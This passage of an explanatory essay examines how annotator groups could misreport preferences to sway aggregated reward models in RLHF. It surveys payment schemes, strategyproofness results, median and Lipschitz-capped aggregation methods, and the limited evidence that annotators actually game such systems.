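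With these payments, every group does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly, and no honest group ends up with a negative net benefit. For the common penalties, including KL, any other payment rule that guarantees honesty can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the company's version of a group's scores is off by at most $\epsilon$, the group can gain at most $2\epsilon$ per member by lying. In the experiment with three groups, overstating its size by half reduced the largest group's benefit after payment from 0.57 to 0.50.

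The guarantee assumes that a full point of normalized score is worth the same amount of money to each member of every group, because it treats a group's benefit as its normalized score minus its payment. Suppose the company charges $1,000 per point, but the difference between the best and worst response is worth $10,000 to group 1. Group 1 then ends up with $9,200 if it lies and $5,000 if it is honest. To set a price, the company would need to know how much that difference is worth to each group, and normalization removes this information.

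Computing the payments also takes an extra training run per group, to find the best policy without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximating these policies with checkpoints saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee, or with shorter runs, which can make some payments negative. Their method requires an objective that is a sum, so it doesn't extend to the max-min or Nash rule.

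Such charges are conceivable for business customers who already share the cost of training, but much less realistic for annotators, who normally expect developers to pay them. A developer could deduct the charge from annotators' wages, but those who need the money would then be less free to object to a response than those who don't. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes financial incentives as often impractical and looks for rules that work without them.

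One alternative is to reward accurate labelers with more influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeatedly adjust each labeler's weight based on how accurate their feedback is. They prove that labelers then report truthfully and that the method's total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But measuring accuracy requires a standard to check the feedback against, which may exist for factual questions but not when two groups disagree about what is respectful.

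### Lying to a sum or a max-min rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if each labeler does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. They prove that strategyproofness fails for both MaxMin-RLHF and Pessimistic Social Welfare, which is Zhong and colleagues' method of maximizing summed rewards using deliberately cautious estimates. Each labeler has a separate reward model, so the same argument applies to groups.

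In their examples, a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Response x has features (½, ½) and response y has (¾, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), so x gets a score of 0.5 and y gets 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting weights of (1, −1), the score for x falls to 0 and the score for y stays at 0.75.

| Rule | Labeler 2's weights | Labeler 2's scores for x and y | Honest result | Result after the misreport |
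|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0 | x, by 1 to 0.75 | y, by 0.75 to 0.5 |
| Max-min | (½, ½) | 0.5 and 0.375 | x, by 0.5 to 0.375 | y, by 0.375 to 0 |

Labeler 1 gains 0.25 under both rules. These examples use raw scores, and normalization can change who benefits from lying. Suppose the reference set also includes a response that both labelers score 0, and the developer applies min-max normalization. In the sum example, the misreport then only produces a tie. In the max-min example, y wins when both labelers are honest, because the lower of its two normalized scores is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for x. Labeler 1 then has no reason to lie. Labeler 2 can make x win by claiming to care only about the second feature, which reduces y's normalized score to 0.

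Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one lying labeler can do almost unlimited damage when raw rewards are summed. Suppose nine of ten labelers score response x about 1 and response y 0, while the tenth's true scores are 0 for x and 0.01 for y. Response y also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The tenth labeler claims to care intensely about that feature, which raises their reported score for y just above the other nine labelers' total for x. Response y then wins, so the liar gains 0.01 and the others lose almost 9 in total. This attack depends on scale, so min-max normalization over the two responses would defeat it, and x would win by 9 to 1.

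No normalization method can remove the problem entirely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable total. For methods that pick a single response, they use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes must be a dictatorship. They use a related theorem for policies that mix responses.

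Suppose ten people each give a different favorite response a score of 1, the same second choice 0.99, and everything else close to 0. A dictator's favorite has a total score of about 1, while the shared second choice has 9.9. Each labeler's scores in the proof already run from 0 to 1, so min-max normalization doesn't change the result.

### A median instead of a sum

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It has three steps:

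1. Fit each labeler's feature weights by maximum likelihood, together with a range of plausible values.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across labelers.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with those ranges.

A median limits exaggeration because a labeler who is already above it can't raise it by reporting an even larger number. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can adjust every feature independently. This is a strong assumption, since a response can't be both very short and very detailed. If this assumption holds and the fitted weights are exact, only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Multiplying a labeler's weights by a positive constant doesn't change their signs, so the developer doesn't need to normalize them.

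With real data, estimation errors can flip a sign, which makes some gaming possible. The bound on the possible gain shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler. This bound holds only if each labeler's comparisons cover every policy that a lie might bring about, not just the best one.

The paper bounds the loss in average reward by a multiple of $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, if the data cover the best policy well. More comparisons reduce only the second term. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean and shrinks only as the number of labelers grows, so it could be large with five annotator groups in place of hundreds of individuals.

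That first term is also too optimistic for lopsided populations. According to the proof, the median approaches the mean as the number of labelers grows, but this holds only for some distributions, such as symmetric ones. In the route example, the mean weight on a step-free route is 1.2 but the median is −1, however many people the developer asks. The method would therefore always suggest the stairs, as the sign estimator does. It resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores a small group's real strength of feeling.

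### Other levers

A group may also be able to influence which responses the developer measures. In an earlier example, adding one response that group A disliked made response f win under min-max normalization, so group B would benefit from getting such a response into the reference set, perhaps by writing it. Group A's best defense is to hide its dislike by scoring the new response 0 instead of −3, which keeps its range at 1 and lets response a win again. This is the reverse of the lie in Theorem 4.2, because here exaggerating dislike of an irrelevant response reduces the group's influence. A developer can weaken both tactics by sampling the reference responses from a fixed model and keeping them secret.

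If every group gets equal weight, a group can gain influence by splitting in two. When a developer infers groups from people's choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, members could answer in two slightly different ways so that the algorithm finds two groups. Splitting into identical parts gains nothing under the max-min rule, which maximizes the lowest group score, because duplicating a score doesn't change the minimum. But a few people with an unusual pattern of answers might become a separate group, and the rule could then give them nearly all the weight. If groups are weighted by population, a group could instead overstate its size, for example with fake accounts. Weights based on census figures or verified membership are harder to inflate.

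Annotators who only compare responses can still exaggerate their preferences by changing how consistently they choose. If they become more consistent on every comparison, normalization largely cancels the effect. If they are consistent only on comparisons involving f and choose at random on the rest, their fitted scores will make them appear to care only about f.

A group can't game the normalization this way if everyone always chooses the response they prefer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that standard training then approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. The difference between the two shrinks exponentially as choices become more consistent. A developer could move toward this limit by asking each person the same question several times and keeping only the most frequent answer, but that would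 discard evidence of how strongly people feel.

### Capping each person's effect

A developer can limit how much any lie changes the result, rather than remove the incentive to lie. Allouah and colleagues define a voting method as $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing one voter's scores changes no item's final score by more than $L$. A mean fails this test because one extreme score can move it by any amount. A median also fails when few people score an item, because a single voter may then decide the result.

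Their method Mehestan, which puts voters on a common scale by comparing their scores for shared items, passes the test. Its last step uses a modified median:

$$\arg\min_z\; \frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n |z-\theta_n|$$

Here $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s rescaled score for the item, and the first term pulls the result toward zero. With $L = 0.1$, a lone voter who gives an item a score of 100 moves this median from 0 to 0.1, and a score of 1,000,000 would have the same effect. Mehestan also limits each voter's effect on other voters' scales, because a malicious voter could otherwise distort the normalization. Allouah and colleagues note that scaling everyone by a chosen set of anchor items usually fails the test, since a change in the set can make the results jump.

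The cap also limits honest voters. If three people sincerely give an item a score of 1, the modified median with $L = 0.1$ is only 0.3, and it takes ten of them to reach 1. The number of voters that guarantees recovery of a unanimous opinion is proportional to $1/L$. For the earlier example with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the paper's formula guarantees recovery with more than 1,280 voters per item when $L = 0.1$, though the method often works with far fewer.

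Coordination weakens the protection, because $F$ voters can shift an item's score by up to $F \times L$. When voters are unanimous, the final scores are guaranteed only to span at least 1 point, and ten coordinated voters with $L = 0.1$ could move an item that far. In simulations with 150 voters, setting $L$ to 0.1 made the method more tolerant of malicious voters and only slightly less accurate without them. However, the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, and deliberate attackers would choose theirs more carefully. Capping each voter's influence reduces the gain from lying but doesn't make honesty the best strategy, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the method is strategyproof.

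The cap is more useful within a group, where it can stop a few annotators from controlling the group's scores. Applying it to whole groups would make little sense, since each of five groups should be able to change the result substantially. Even within a group, later normalization can undo the cap. If the cap is 0.1 points and the group's final scores span only 0.2 points, min-max normalization multiplies them by five, so one annotator's possible effect grows to about 0.5 points.

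### What annotators actually do

There seems to be no documented case of annotators gaming the normalization of group reward models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the Borda count implicit in pooled training can give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. The result does not show that annotators actually do so.

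*Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) offers some evidence from workplaces where employees rated themselves and their colleagues. On average, an employee's percentile rank would have been about 6.5% better if only their own ratings had counted. Employees also tended to place themselves in the top half of their department, which was required for promotion. The paper interprets this as self-interested manipulation, but people who sincerely overrate themselves would produce the same pattern. These employees also had far more at stake than most annotators do.

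Annotators may be more interested in saving effort than in gaming the normalization. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data. They showed a weak tendency to underreport errors, which reduced their workload. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

Strategic answers would also be hard to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, found a directional bias in inconsistent answers, but that doesn't prove that anyone was lying.

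Gaming normalization takes more knowledge than most annotators have. Group A would need to know the normalization method, the reference responses, the nominal weights and roughly how group B scores each response. A wrong guess can leave group A worse off. Suppose group B mildly likes b instead of a, but group A still pretends to like only a. Response f then wins anyway, by 2.74 to 2.68. If the policy samples with $\beta = 1$, group A's true average falls from 0.61 to 0.50.

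The lie also requires coordination, because one annotator barely changes a group's average. But it may not require many people when the result is close. If group A's scores are the average of its members' scores, about 14% of the members could make *a* win under z-scoring by reporting that they like only *a*. An advocacy organization whose members volunteer as annotators could plausibly manage that, especially if the developer publishes the aggregation rule. Paid annotators who work separately and don't know which group they belong to would find it much harder.
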